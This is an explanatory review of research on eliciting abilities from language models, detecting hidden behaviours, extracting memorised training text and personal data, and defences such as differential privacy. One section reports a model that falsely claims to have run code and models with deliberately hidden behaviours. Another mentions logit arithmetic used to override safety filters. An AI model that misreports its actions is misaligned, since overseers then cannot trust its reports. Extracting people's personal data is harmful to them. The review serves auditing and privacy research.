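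*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a sharper difference between large and small models. Training on 29 reasoning examples from DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning ability in the version of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 32 billion weights. A small adapter with 0.03 per cent as many trained weights also worked. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved only slightly or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of other reasoning examples.

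Morris and colleagues, however, got large gains from a 7-billion-parameter model while training far fewer parameters. This is probably because they used rewards, while the other experiment trained models to imitate written solutions. Imitation makes a model learn details of wording and layout that do not matter to the answer. When Morris and colleagues tried imitation with 13 parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose only to 83 per cent, and they found that imitation needs an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to match rewards. So a 7-billion-parameter model may still have the ability even if training on 29 examples does not improve it.

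### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

An adapter of 26 bytes is too small to hold the rules of arithmetic or the English needed to understand a word problem. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make this intuition measurable by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. The model's weights and standard software libraries don't count towards that length, but everything else the program uses does, such as a prompt, training examples or an adapter. If a short program is enough, the model already held most of what the task requires.

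None of the three base models tested scored above 29.6 per cent on GSM8K before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. The researchers also applied their methods to untrained models with random weights. The best result for an untrained Olmo 3 7B was 1.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for the pre-trained version, so the ability must come largely from pre-training.

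Some researchers object that a model's performance often keeps improving with much more training, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a short program may reach a good score while the best score takes far more information. For one pre-trained model with 3 billion weights, the GSM8K score stopped rising only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. Researchers have no general way to calculate the shortest possible program and can only find short ones, so the true complexity may be lower than their estimates.

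In other cases the small component clearly supplies the knowledge. Liu and colleagues used small models to improve GPT-3.5's answers about recent events. Any information about events after GPT-3.5's training must have come from the small models. A learned prompt that brings out memorised text raises a similar doubt, because the prompt might store some of the text itself.

### Excess description length

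Eliciting an ability the model already has and teaching it a new one can both raise it from the same low test score to the same high one, so scores before and after training cannot distinguish the two. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) instead measures how much useful information a model takes in during training.

The calculation starts with the number of bits needed to encode a label, which is the correct answer to a training example. If the model gives the label a probability of p, encoding it takes −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits.

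Donoway and colleagues explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code based on the model's predictions, so an answer the model expects takes few bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him its weights.

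To calculate excess description length, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Record how many bits each label costs just before the model trains on it, and add these up over the first pass through the data.
2. Finish the training and measure the average cost of a label on new examples of the same kind.
3. Multiply that average by the number of training examples and subtract the result from the first total.

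As a formula, with n training examples and L as the final model's average cost on new examples:

EDL = (sum of the n label costs during learning) − n × L

Suppose two hypothetical models are each trained on 1,000 examples. Both start at 3 bits per label and end at 1 bit, so they look equally good both before and after training. The first model needs 3 bits for the first label and 1 bit for every other, because one example is enough to show it what to do. Its total is 1,002 bits, which is 2 more than the 1,000 it would need at its final rate. The second model improves evenly over the whole set and averages 2 bits per label. Its total is 2,000 bits, an excess of 1,000, which means it had to learn much more from the data.

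The excess also stays close to zero when the labels are random, as it should, because a model can memorise random labels but gets no better at predicting new ones.

The total excess is small for the size of the improvement when training brings out an existing ability, and large when it teaches a new one. The excess per example falls as the training set grows if the ability already existed, but may rise at first if the ability is new. This rise can happen when a task has many parts and the model can do little until it has seen most of them. If each example shows one of 50 parts at random, seeing them all takes about 225 examples on average.

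A small adapter also starts to fall clearly behind full training at a lower excess per trained parameter when eliciting than when teaching. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, this happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when eliciting and above about 1 bit when teaching. They do not yet have a theoretical explanation for these thresholds.

The measure appears to work in practice. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies it to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, sometimes only a few bits from a single example. The most convincing evidence comes from a test in which Donoway and colleagues controlled what the model already knew. They report that when they first taught it a skill such as multiplication in a different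 notation, it later needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information for the target task, and the pattern changed from teaching to eliciting.

The result depends on the training procedure, so two models can be compared only if they were trained with the same one. A model that first has to learn an answer format, such as beginning with "The answer is", can show an early drop in excess per example that is unrelated to the ability being tested. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their analysis covers only training on example answers, so it does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, which Morris and colleagues used.

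Rare abilities are especially hard for auditors to detect because the measure averages over all inputs. If a model learns a rule that saves 1 bit on one input in a hundred, the average improves by only 0.01 bits per example. Auditors also cannot tell from a low excess whether a model understands a task or relies on a shortcut.

### Turning the difference into a test

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use a related idea to look for unwanted behaviour. They train a model on obvious examples of the behaviour but update only a random share of its trainable parameters. A model that already tends to behave this way should learn the behaviour with a smaller share updated. They divide the model's behaviour score by its score after full training, which updates all of these parameters, so a value near 1 means the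 limited training was almost as effective.

Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger these claims, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When they trained 5 per cent of an adapter's numbers, the value was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Only an intermediate share revealed this difference, because the model learned none of the three behaviours when they trained too few numbers and all three when they trained every number.

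An auditor cannot know in advance what share of the adapter to train. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, is known to express distress in long conversations. In one experiment, training 5 per cent of the adapter brought this out about as fully as training all of it, but in another it took 15 to 25 per cent. Auditors would therefore have to try several shares and compare the results with control behaviours or models.

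The method also worked on models in which researchers had deliberately hidden a behaviour. But Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. It needs examples of the behaviour, so it cannot find one that nobody has thought of. It also does not reveal what triggers the behaviour in normal use.

### Who else could do it

Donoway and colleagues conclude that people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that a model already has, whereas teaching it a new one takes more information, and developers can better predict how much. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that developers considering whether to release a model's weights could compare how much information somebody needs to do a dangerous task with and without the model. If the difference is small, releasing the weights does not make the task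 much easier.

A small amount of information can still take a lot of computation to find. To train their 13 numbers, Morris and colleagues had the model make 90,000 attempts in one training run, with four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. They also repeated the training with different settings. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. But once someone has found a 26-byte update, anyone with the same model can reuse it with almost no extra work.

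Access is another barrier, because many commercial services reveal neither a model's weights nor its output scores. Open models provide both, and *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* cites earlier research that used the same arithmetic to override safety filters.

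## How do learned prompts and prompt-writing models bring out more memorised text?

A soft prompt, which is a few trained numbers added to a model's input, can bring out memorised text as well as abilities the model already has. Researchers can extract more memorised text than the plain prefix-suffix test does by placing a soft prompt before the prefix, or by having a second language model write a question that replaces the prefix. Either way, they have to make sure that the prompt does not contain the text they are looking for.

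### One soft prompt for all passages

In *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023) trained soft prompts for two GPT-Neo models, with 125 million and 1.3 billion weights. They used a public benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, the data on which GPT-Neo was trained. Each passage has a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens. The experiment had two stages:

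1. **Training.** The researchers placed the soft prompt before 14,000 of the prefixes and adjusted its numbers so that the model gave the correct suffixes a higher probability. The model's own weights stayed fixed.
2. **Testing.** They placed the finished prompt before the other 1,000 prefixes, let the model continue by greedy decoding and counted the exact suffixes.

The plain test extracted 16.9 per cent of the test suffixes from the smaller model and 45.0 per cent from the larger one. A soft prompt of 100 vectors raised each rate by about 9 percentage points, to 25.8 and 54.3 per cent. For the larger model, the prompt consists of about 205,000 numbers, which is 0.016 per cent of the number of weights in the model.

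Training a soft prompt requires white-box access and some passages known to be in the training data. Such passages are often easy to find, since developers train on public web pages. An attacker who has the weights could train a prompt on public passages and then use it to extract private ones.

Lengthening the prompts beyond 100 vectors helped little further. The gain was larger for long suffixes (9.3 points at 50 tokens) than for short ones (5.3 points at 5 tokens). Ozdayi and colleagues did not analyse what their prompts had learned, so it is unclear from the experiment why one prompt helps with so many unrelated passages.

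Soft prompts help less when the model already has a long prefix. *CoSPED* (Yang, Fok and Thing, 2025) compared longer soft prompts with longer prefixes on GPT-Neo 1.3B, using an improved training method. It extracted 55.7 per cent of the suffixes with a soft prompt of 20 vectors and a prefix of 50 tokens. Lengthening the soft prompt to 100 vectors raised this to 64.5 per cent, while lengthening the prefix to 100 tokens raised it to 79.5 per cent. An auditor who has the training data should therefore try a longer prefix first. A soft prompt is more useful to someone who knows only the first few words of a passage.

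### Choosing among several guesses

An attacker who does not know the real suffix also has to decide which outputs to believe. Zhang, Wen and Huang (2023), in *ETHICIST*, combined a soft prompt with a way of ranking guesses. They sampled 100 suffixes for each prefix and gave each distinct suffix a confidence score:

confidence of suffix i = (rᵢ × pᵢ) / (sum of r × p over all the distinct suffixes)

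Here r is the number of times the suffix appeared among the samples and p is its generation probability. A score near 1 means one suffix dominates the samples. The score compares only suffixes for the same prefix, so it does not favour passages just because their common words make them easy to predict.

When training the soft prompt, Zhang and colleagues also gave extra weight to the tokens that the model predicted worst, because a single improbable token can keep the model from producing an otherwise likely suffix.

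On GPT-Neo 1.3B, this method extracted 62.8 per cent of the test suffixes. The best comparison method, which also sampled many suffixes and picked one but used no soft prompt, extracted 51.9 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the soft prompt, since removing it lowered the rate to 50.9 per cent, while removing the confidence score lowered it only to 62.3 per cent.

The confidence score mainly helps an attacker know when to stop. The researchers ranked their 1,000 guesses from most to least confident and counted the correct ones before the hundredth mistake, finding about 538 with the score and 475 without it. For more than 30 per cent of the prefixes, none of the 100 samples was correct.

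These percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary training text because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the benchmark contains only passages that a model reproduces exactly given a long enough prefix. The results compare methods on text known to be extractable and don't measure how much of the Pile a model has memorised.

### A new soft prompt for each passage

A fixed soft prompt is the same for every prefix, whether the prefix comes from a news article or a software licence. In *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024) instead kept the target model frozen and trained a second network, the generator, to read each prefix and produce a soft prompt for it. Like the fixed prompt, this method requires the target model's weights.

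At the start of training, the generator passes the prefix's own vectors through unchanged. When the researchers started with random numbers instead, the target model could not use the resulting prompts and extraction fell to zero.

They tested GPT-Neo and Pythia on the same benchmark of 15,000 passages, and StarCoderBase, a family of models that write code, on 40,000 pieces of code from its training data. They measured results only on passages they had not used to train the generator. The table shows the share of suffixes extracted exactly.

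| Model | Prefix only | Fixed soft prompt | Generated soft prompt | Gain over prefix only (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 18.9% | 23.9% | 42.1% | 23.2 | 123% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 46.0% | 53.2% | 65.1% | 19.1 | 42% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 54.0% | 64.1% | 70.2% | 16.2 | 30% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.6% | 31.8% | 51.3% | 27.7 | 117% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 41.6% | 49.7% | 61.7% | 20.1 | 48% |
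| Pythia 2.8B | 51.7% | 58.5% | 66.9% | 15.2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 56.1% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 14.1 | 25% |
| StarCoderBase 1B | 6.2% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 2.0 | 32% |
| StarCoderBase 3B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 2.3 | 32% |
| StarCoderBase 7B | 9.1% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 1.9 | 21% |

Wang and colleagues summarise these results as relative gains of up to 112.75 per cent for text and 32.26 per cent for code. The text figure appears to be an error, because a rise from 18.9 to 42.1 per cent is a gain of 122.75 per cent.

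Relative gains can also mislead about how much more text comes out. The 32.26 per cent gain for StarCoderBase 1B amounts to 2 more passages in every 100, because the plain test extracted only about 6. GPT-Neo 2.7B's slightly smaller relative gain of 30 per cent amounts to 16 more passages in every 100. The code passages were a random sample, which probably explains part of the difference. If a 30 per cent gain also held for ordinary web text, of which the plain test extracts 1 per cent, it would add only 0.3 percentage points.

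The generator outperforms a fixed soft prompt because it fits the prompt to each prefix, not because it has many more trained parameters. When the researchers gave the generator the same input for every passage, the rate on GPT-Neo 2.7B fell from 70.2 to 63.0 per cent, about the same as with a fixed soft prompt.

Learning the prompt also matters. Placing arbitrary words before the prefix lowered the extraction rate for every model, and repeating the prefix cut GPT-Neo 1.3B's rate from 46 to 10 per cent.

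The gains are largest for the smallest models. With generated prompts, GPT-Neo 125M reproduced nearly as many passages as a model ten times its size did in the plain test. A developer who relies on the plain test could therefore underestimate how much a small model has memorised.

### The same method as a defence

Ozdayi and colleagues also trained soft prompts to reduce the extraction of memorised text. A company that offers a model online could add such a prompt to every request. A single trained vector cut the extraction rate of GPT-Neo 1.3B from 45.0 to 1.0 per cent. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 9.2 to 10.8.

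They tested this defence only against the plain prefix test, not against their own extraction method. That method requires the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can leave out the defensive prompt, which does not remove the memorised text from the model.

Yang and colleagues instead edited the weights to make the model less likely to produce the first token of each memorised suffix. Exact extraction with their soft prompt fell from 63.9 per cent to zero. But a model that gets the first token wrong fails an exact-match test even if it could still produce the other 49, so this result does not show that the edit removed the passages from the model.

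### When the prompt stores the answer

A soft prompt can hold a long passage of text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one input vector per passage until a frozen model reproduced that passage. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99 per cent of the tokens correct. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes much the same technique, in which the vector belongs to a new token added to the model's vocabulary.

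The method worked equally well on fan fiction that appeared online only after the model's release, and it also worked on random sequences of up to 792 tokens of words. The model could not have memorised any of these texts, so the information must have come from the vector. With 16 vectors, the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, as much text as 143 of the benchmark's suffixes.

If an auditor trains a soft prompt on a passage and then extracts that same passage, the result is not evidence that the model memorised it, because the prompt itself may contain the passage. No passage must therefore be used for both training and testing, a rule that Ozdayi, Zhang, Wang and their colleagues all follow. A prompt trained on 14,000 passages cannot contain the 1,000 used for testing, except where they share wording, as two copies of a software licence might.

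Even with disjoint training and test sets, a soft prompt might make a model better at guessing predictable text as well as at recalling memorised text. Ozdayi and colleagues provide a partial check, because they also ran the plain test on GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile. The version with 1.5 billion weights produced 1.9 per cent of the suffixes, so few of them are easy to guess from the prefix alone. But they did not train a soft prompt for GPT-2, so they did not measure how many more it could have guessed with one.

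### A language model that writes the prompts

An auditor who can only exchange text with a model cannot use soft prompts. In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) developed a method for such auditors, in which one assistant model searches for questions that make another repeat its training data. The auditor model was Zephyr, an open assistant with 7 billion weights. The targets were open assistants with 7 to 30 billion weights, including Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu, which were built on the first generation of Llama.

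The procedure starts with a training passage of 200 to 500 tokens. GPT-4 turns it into a question that asks for such a text. Zephyr then rewords the question 24 times, the target answers each version, and the best-scoring question starts the next round. After three rounds, the researchers keep the best question overall. All the improvement comes from selecting among the questions, as the researchers do not train either model.

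The score rewards overlap between the answer and the real suffix, and penalises overlap between the question and the suffix:

score = a × overlap(answer, suffix) − (1 − a) × overlap(question, suffix)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Without the penalty, the best question would contain the suffix and a request to repeat it. The method needs the penalty because it searches for a question separately for each passage, using that passage's own suffix, so the researchers could not rely on disjoint sets.

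The table gives ROUGE-L scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the 7-billion-weight version of Tulu. ROUGE-L measures overlap by finding the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between.

| Source of passages | Answer overlap, original prefix | Answer overlap, rewritten question | Prompt overlap, original prefix | Prompt overlap, rewritten question |
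|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (GitHub) | 27.4 | 35.9 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Scientific papers | 20.7 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 17.0 | 22.1 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| Web pages (C4) | 13.7 | 21.0 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Books | 17.2 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 7.9 |

The rewritten questions drew out answers closer to the training text than the original prefixes did, even though the questions shared fewer words with the suffix. Kassem and colleagues put the overall improvement for assistant models at 23.7 per cent. When they used the original prefixes of book passages, they measured an overlap of 20.8 for the base version of Llama and only 17.2 for the assistant model Tulu, which made Tulu look safer, but its overlap was higher than the base model's when they used the rewritten questions.

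A larger auditor model was not clearly better. Zephyr did better than GPT-4 on 200-token passages, and GPT-4 matched it only at 500 tokens. Using the target model as its own auditor also worked less well than using Zephyr.

These gains may be overstated, because the plain test got one attempt per passage while the new method kept the best of more than 70 answers, chosen by the same overlap measure the researchers reported. Picking the best of that many answers would probably raise the score even if the questions were no better on average. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of queries.

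ROUGE-L also gives credit for ordinary similarity. Kassem and colleagues found an overlap of 23.3 when they ran their method on books that were in the training data, and 16.7 on books that were not. The difference suggests that the method draws out some memorised text. But an overlap of nearly 17 is possible without memorisation, so the scores do not measure the share of a passage that the model has memorised.

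The researchers also tested a version of Llama 2 that others had altered to forget the Harry Potter books. Overlap with the books was 10.2 with the original prefixes and 23.6 with rewritten questions. They conclude that the model had not fully forgotten the books. That may be right, but the part of the increase that comes from memorised text could be much smaller than the total, since rewritten questions also produced considerable overlap for books the model had not seen.

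Finally, the penalty only counts shared words, so a question can avoid a passage's wording and still describe what happens in it. In a further test, GPT-4 wrote the first question from the prefix alone and the results were similar, but the selection of later questions still depended on the suffix. For attackers who do not have the suffix, Kassem and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions would work. It scored 70 per cent on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, so it was far from reliable.

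### Is the original prefix an upper bound?

Researchers long assumed that no prompt could bring out more memorised text than the passage's own beginning, which would make the plain prefix test an upper bound on what an attacker could extract. The 2024 survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* notes this assumption in earlier work, and Kassem and colleagues attribute it to Carlini and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments established the test.

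Ozdayi and colleagues extracted 9 more passages in every 100 with a learned soft prompt than without one. They kept the benchmark, the prefixes and the decoding rule the same.

Earlier work also found that the prefix test misses some memorised text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-J with short random snippets of Wikipedia, generated several hundred billion tokens, and compared the output with the results of the prefix test. Together, the two methods extracted 5,628 of the sequences compared, and 618 of these (11 per cent) came out only with the random snippets. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the prefix test missed them because it used greedy decoding. This fits the later finding that sampling extracts many emails that greedy decoding misses, so the decoding rule may explain the misses as much as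 the prefix does.

The prefix test still found 89 per cent of these sequences, and more than half of them came out only in that test. The test is a reasonable guide to how much an attacker without the training data could extract, but the true amount could be higher.

More recent work has found exceptions in newer models. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested assistant versions of Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B on 50,000 passages of web text. They measured the probability of each passage's suffix given its prefix alone, then again with either a related or an unrelated document before the prefix. A passage counted as extractable if the model would produce the suffix at least once in about nine million attempts.

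The added document usually made extraction harder, but some passages became extractable only with it. Nearly all the passages that became or stopped being extractable were close to the threshold, so their probabilities may have changed only a little. Strongly memorised passages could usually be extracted with or without the document, especially when the prefix was long.

A model may reproduce memorised text without being given a prefix. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), when OLMo 3 wrote without a prompt, the longest stretch it copied from its training data averaged 53 tokens, about twice as long as when it was given real prefixes. Ordinary questions and requests brought out much less training text than prefixes did. This suggests that Kassem and colleagues' results depend on their search for effective questions, and that everyday questions would bring out less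 memorised text.

Using longer prefixes also does not establish how much a model has memorised. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prefixes for several books, the share they could extract eventually levelled off, but it may level off at a different point with another prompt or decoding rule.

It is unclear how much learned prompts would add on current models, because the evidence comes from old ones. GPT-Neo dates from 2021, and Pythia, StarCoderBase and the first Llama from 2023. In 2025, Yang and colleagues confirmed that soft prompts extract more than the plain test, with rates close to those Ozdayi, Zhang and their colleagues had reported, but they also used GPT-Neo 1.3B and Pythia 1.4B. The 2026 studies of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 varied only ordinary text, not learned prompts. They support the conclusion that the original prefix can miss memorised text, but an auditor cannot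 assume that a soft prompt would add another 9 or 19 points on a model released this year.

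## How much personal data can be drawn out of a model?

Most of the experiments so far looked for passages of about 50 tokens, which a model is unlikely to reproduce by chance. Personal details are much shorter. In the Enron emails, email addresses average about 10 tokens and phone numbers about 6 (Keum, Shin and colleagues, 2025, *Private Investigator*). Many details appear only once in the training data, which makes them hard to extract. Personal details are also easy to guess or invent. Anyone who knows a person's name and their employer's email format can often work out that person's address. An auditor who finds a phone number in a model's output therefore has to check whether it is real and, if so, whether the model memorised it.

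### Memorised, inferred or invented

A model may have memorised a detail from its training data, worked it out correctly from other information, or made it up. Counting strings that look like personal data does not distinguish between these cases.

In one experiment, few of the contact details that a model produced matched known real ones. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, gave GPT-Neo 1.3B 5,000 prompts that led up to a contact detail. On average, the model wrote 1,632 different strings formatted as email addresses, of which only 27 matched any of the 86,689 real addresses from the Enron emails in the Pile. For phone numbers, 15 out of 939 matched. The true totals may be higher, because the researchers did not check for real details from other parts of the Pile.

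Larger models produced more real details. With generic prompts containing no text from real emails, Pythia 160M gave 6 real addresses per 5,000 prompts, Pythia 1.4B gave 263 and GPT-J gave 374. For GPT-J, 7.5 per cent of the address-like strings were real, compared with 0.3 per cent for the smallest Pythia model.

Repetition made the biggest difference. Across all their experiments, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in the training data (0.2 per cent) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times (26.9 per cent). An address in an email signature can appear that often because every reply copies it.

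Even a match with the training data does not prove that the model memorised the detail. If a company forms its email addresses from first and last names, a model that has learned the pattern can combine common names and sometimes produce a real employee's address. Phone numbers are also easier to guess if the model knows the first six digits, which a company's numbers often share, because that leaves only 10,000 possible endings. By comparison, a random ten-digit number has about a one in 367,000 chance of matching one of the 27,262 numbers on the researchers' list.

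Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much the prompt gives away. They took email addresses and phone numbers from web text in 32 languages and gave the model the 100 tokens before each one. They then calculated an overlap score:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and detail, divided by the length of the detail

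An overlap score near 1 means the prompt already contains almost the whole detail, as when a fax number comes just before a phone number that differs only in the last digit. The largest model the researchers tested, with 13 billion weights, reproduced 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. The overlap averaged 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for the others. When they counted only details with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language.

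Leaving out the easy cases could also hide some memorisation, since a model may have memorised an address it could have guessed. But Luo and colleagues also compared details from the training data with unseen ones, and the model gave both similar probabilities at the same overlap, so memorisation probably contributed little. Their results cover only pre-training on web text, where few personal details are likely to appear as often as an Enron signature.

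A correct guess can harm a person as much as a memorised detail, because either way the model has output their real phone number. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because removing a memorised number from the training data does not stop a model from guessing an address from a name.

### Models trained on private emails

Companies often fine-tune a public model, which means training it further on their own data, such as customer emails. This can expose text that was never on the web. Keum and colleagues studied an attacker who can query such a model and see its token probabilities, but has neither its weights nor the private data. In their method, Private Investigator, the attacker uses a small model they control to choose prompts for the target model.

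They fine-tuned four open models, with 117 million to 2.7 billion weights, on two public email collections, one from Enron and one from the mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. They generated 200,000 texts with each method and counted how many different email addresses, phone numbers and personal names from the training emails appeared in them. The table shows the results for Phi-2, the largest model, after fine-tuning on the Enron emails.

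| Kind of detail | In the training emails | Weakest earlier method | Best earlier method | Private Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 75,307 | 4,825 | 5,732 | 6,079 |
| Phone numbers | 19,228 | 2,320 | 2,505 | 2,954 |
| Personal names | 163,420 | 31,298 | 34,780 | 36,385 |

Private Investigator recovered about 8 per cent of the addresses, 15 per cent of the phone numbers and 22 per cent of the names. Keum and colleagues report that it recovered up to 1,254 more addresses, 634 more phone numbers and 5,087 more names than earlier methods, but those figures compare it with the weakest earlier method in the table. Compared with the best earlier method, it recovered 347 more addresses, 449 more phone numbers and 1,605 more names, gains of about 6, 18 and 5 per cent.

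Private Investigator came first in 17 of 24 comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of detail. It may be most useful to an auditor for finding details that other methods miss. From GPT-Neo, it recovered 2,513 Enron addresses, only 36 more than the best earlier method, but both of the earlier methods checked for overlap had missed 534 of the 2,513. An auditor with the resources should therefore run several methods. More queries also help, with diminishing returns. Generating five times as many texts, a million instead of 200,000, increased the number of addresses recovered only 1.6 times, to about 4,000.

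The names are the weakest evidence of memorisation, because any model that writes emails will produce common names, and some will match by chance. GPT-Neo had already seen Enron emails in the Pile, so its totals do not show how much it memorised during fine-tuning.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Suppose a developer could train a model both with and without a certain record. Because training involves chance, each option could lead to many different models. For any property the finished model might have, such as being able to complete a particular phone number, the guarantee is

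P(property, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(property, without the record) + δ

The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. The first parameter, ε (epsilon), sets how much the record can change the probability. The second, δ (delta), is a very small extra probability that allows for rare exceptions. If ε is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4, so adding the record can raise a property's probability from 1 in 1,000 to at most about 7.4 in 1,000. If ε is 8, the factor is about 2,981, so the same property could become certain.

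Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each record can change the weights in a training step and then adding random noise. The noise also makes the model perform worse.

Keum and colleagues tested this defence, with an ε of 8, when fine-tuning GPT-Neo. They compared it with deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data. The table shows how many details Private Investigator recovered.

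| Kind of detail | No defence | Deduplication | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email addresses | 2,513 | 50 | 111 |
| Enron phone numbers | 2,008 | 94 | 633 |
| W3C email addresses | 740 | 609 | 28 |
| W3C phone numbers | 146 | 17 | 0 |

Differential privacy worked much better than the formal limit for an ε of 8 suggests. The 633 Enron phone numbers may come from GPT-Neo's original training, since differential privacy during fine-tuning does not protect what a model has already memorised. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered about 11 real Enron phone numbers per 5,000 prompts from a GPT-Neo model of the same size that had not been fine-tuned.

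Both defences made the model worse at predicting text. On the Enron emails, its perplexity rose from 5.4 to 18.4 with deduplication and to 28.6 with differential privacy. Deduplication also misses altered copies, because it removes only exact repeats. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a slightly altered copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one, and that such copies are common even in deduplicated data.

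### What the guarantee protects

The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights, pre-trained entirely with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not whole documents or people. Google split long documents into several sequences, and its sampling could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

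Someone whose phone number appears on 20 web pages therefore has much weaker protection than someone whose number appears on one. For text that occurs in k sequences, the standard rule gives

P(property, with all k) ≤ e^(kε) × P(property, without them) + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With VaultGemma's ε of 2, the factor e^(kε) is about 55 for two copies and about 22,000 for five. The last term grows too, and at 13 copies it exceeds 1, so the limit no longer rules anything out. A more exact analysis of the training noise might give a tighter limit, but the protection would still weaken with each added copy.

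Google ran the standard prefix-suffix test on VaultGemma with about a million samples of its training data. The model did not reproduce any of the suffixes, even when a match could differ from the original by up to 10 per cent. All the earlier Gemma models, which Google had trained without differential privacy, reproduced some text. Google's report does not give a separate result for personal data.

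VaultGemma also scores well below Gemma 3 1B, a recent model of its size, on general tests. It answered 11 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, while Gemma 3 1B answered 40 per cent correctly. Google says VaultGemma is roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

### An independent test of VaultGemma

Models are unlikely to memorise most text in a random sample of training data, because it is rarely repeated. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) therefore used text that a model was likely to have memorised, taken from a benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile on which other researchers had tested soft prompts. Removing passages that did not fit VaultGemma's tokens left 14,460. The table shows the share of suffixes that each model completed in one greedy attempt.

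| Model | Exact | Up to 10% different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

The paper's abstract gives VaultGemma's approximate rate as 12.6 per cent. VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8 per cent with five sampled attempts per passage.

VaultGemma's exact rate is about 30 per cent lower than that of Llama 3.2 1B or Gemma 2 2B. Differential privacy may not explain the whole difference. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's training recipe but is about twice as large, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is similar in size but had different training data.

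The result may be consistent with Google's. Diwan and colleagues describe the benchmark passages as appearing at least five times in the Pile. One example is a checksum, a string of seemingly random characters that VaultGemma completed correctly. The model must have memorised the characters, because they would be nearly impossible to guess. But the checksum belongs to a piece of code that web developers paste into their pages, so it probably appeared in the training data far more than 13 times, and the guarantee doesn't cover text repeated that often.

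It is less clear how often the other passages appeared. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses part of the same benchmark and describes its passages as appearing only once. Neither count necessarily applies to VaultGemma, which was trained on a different collection of 13 trillion tokens. Google has not published that collection, so Diwan and colleagues could not check whether, or how often, a passage appeared in it.

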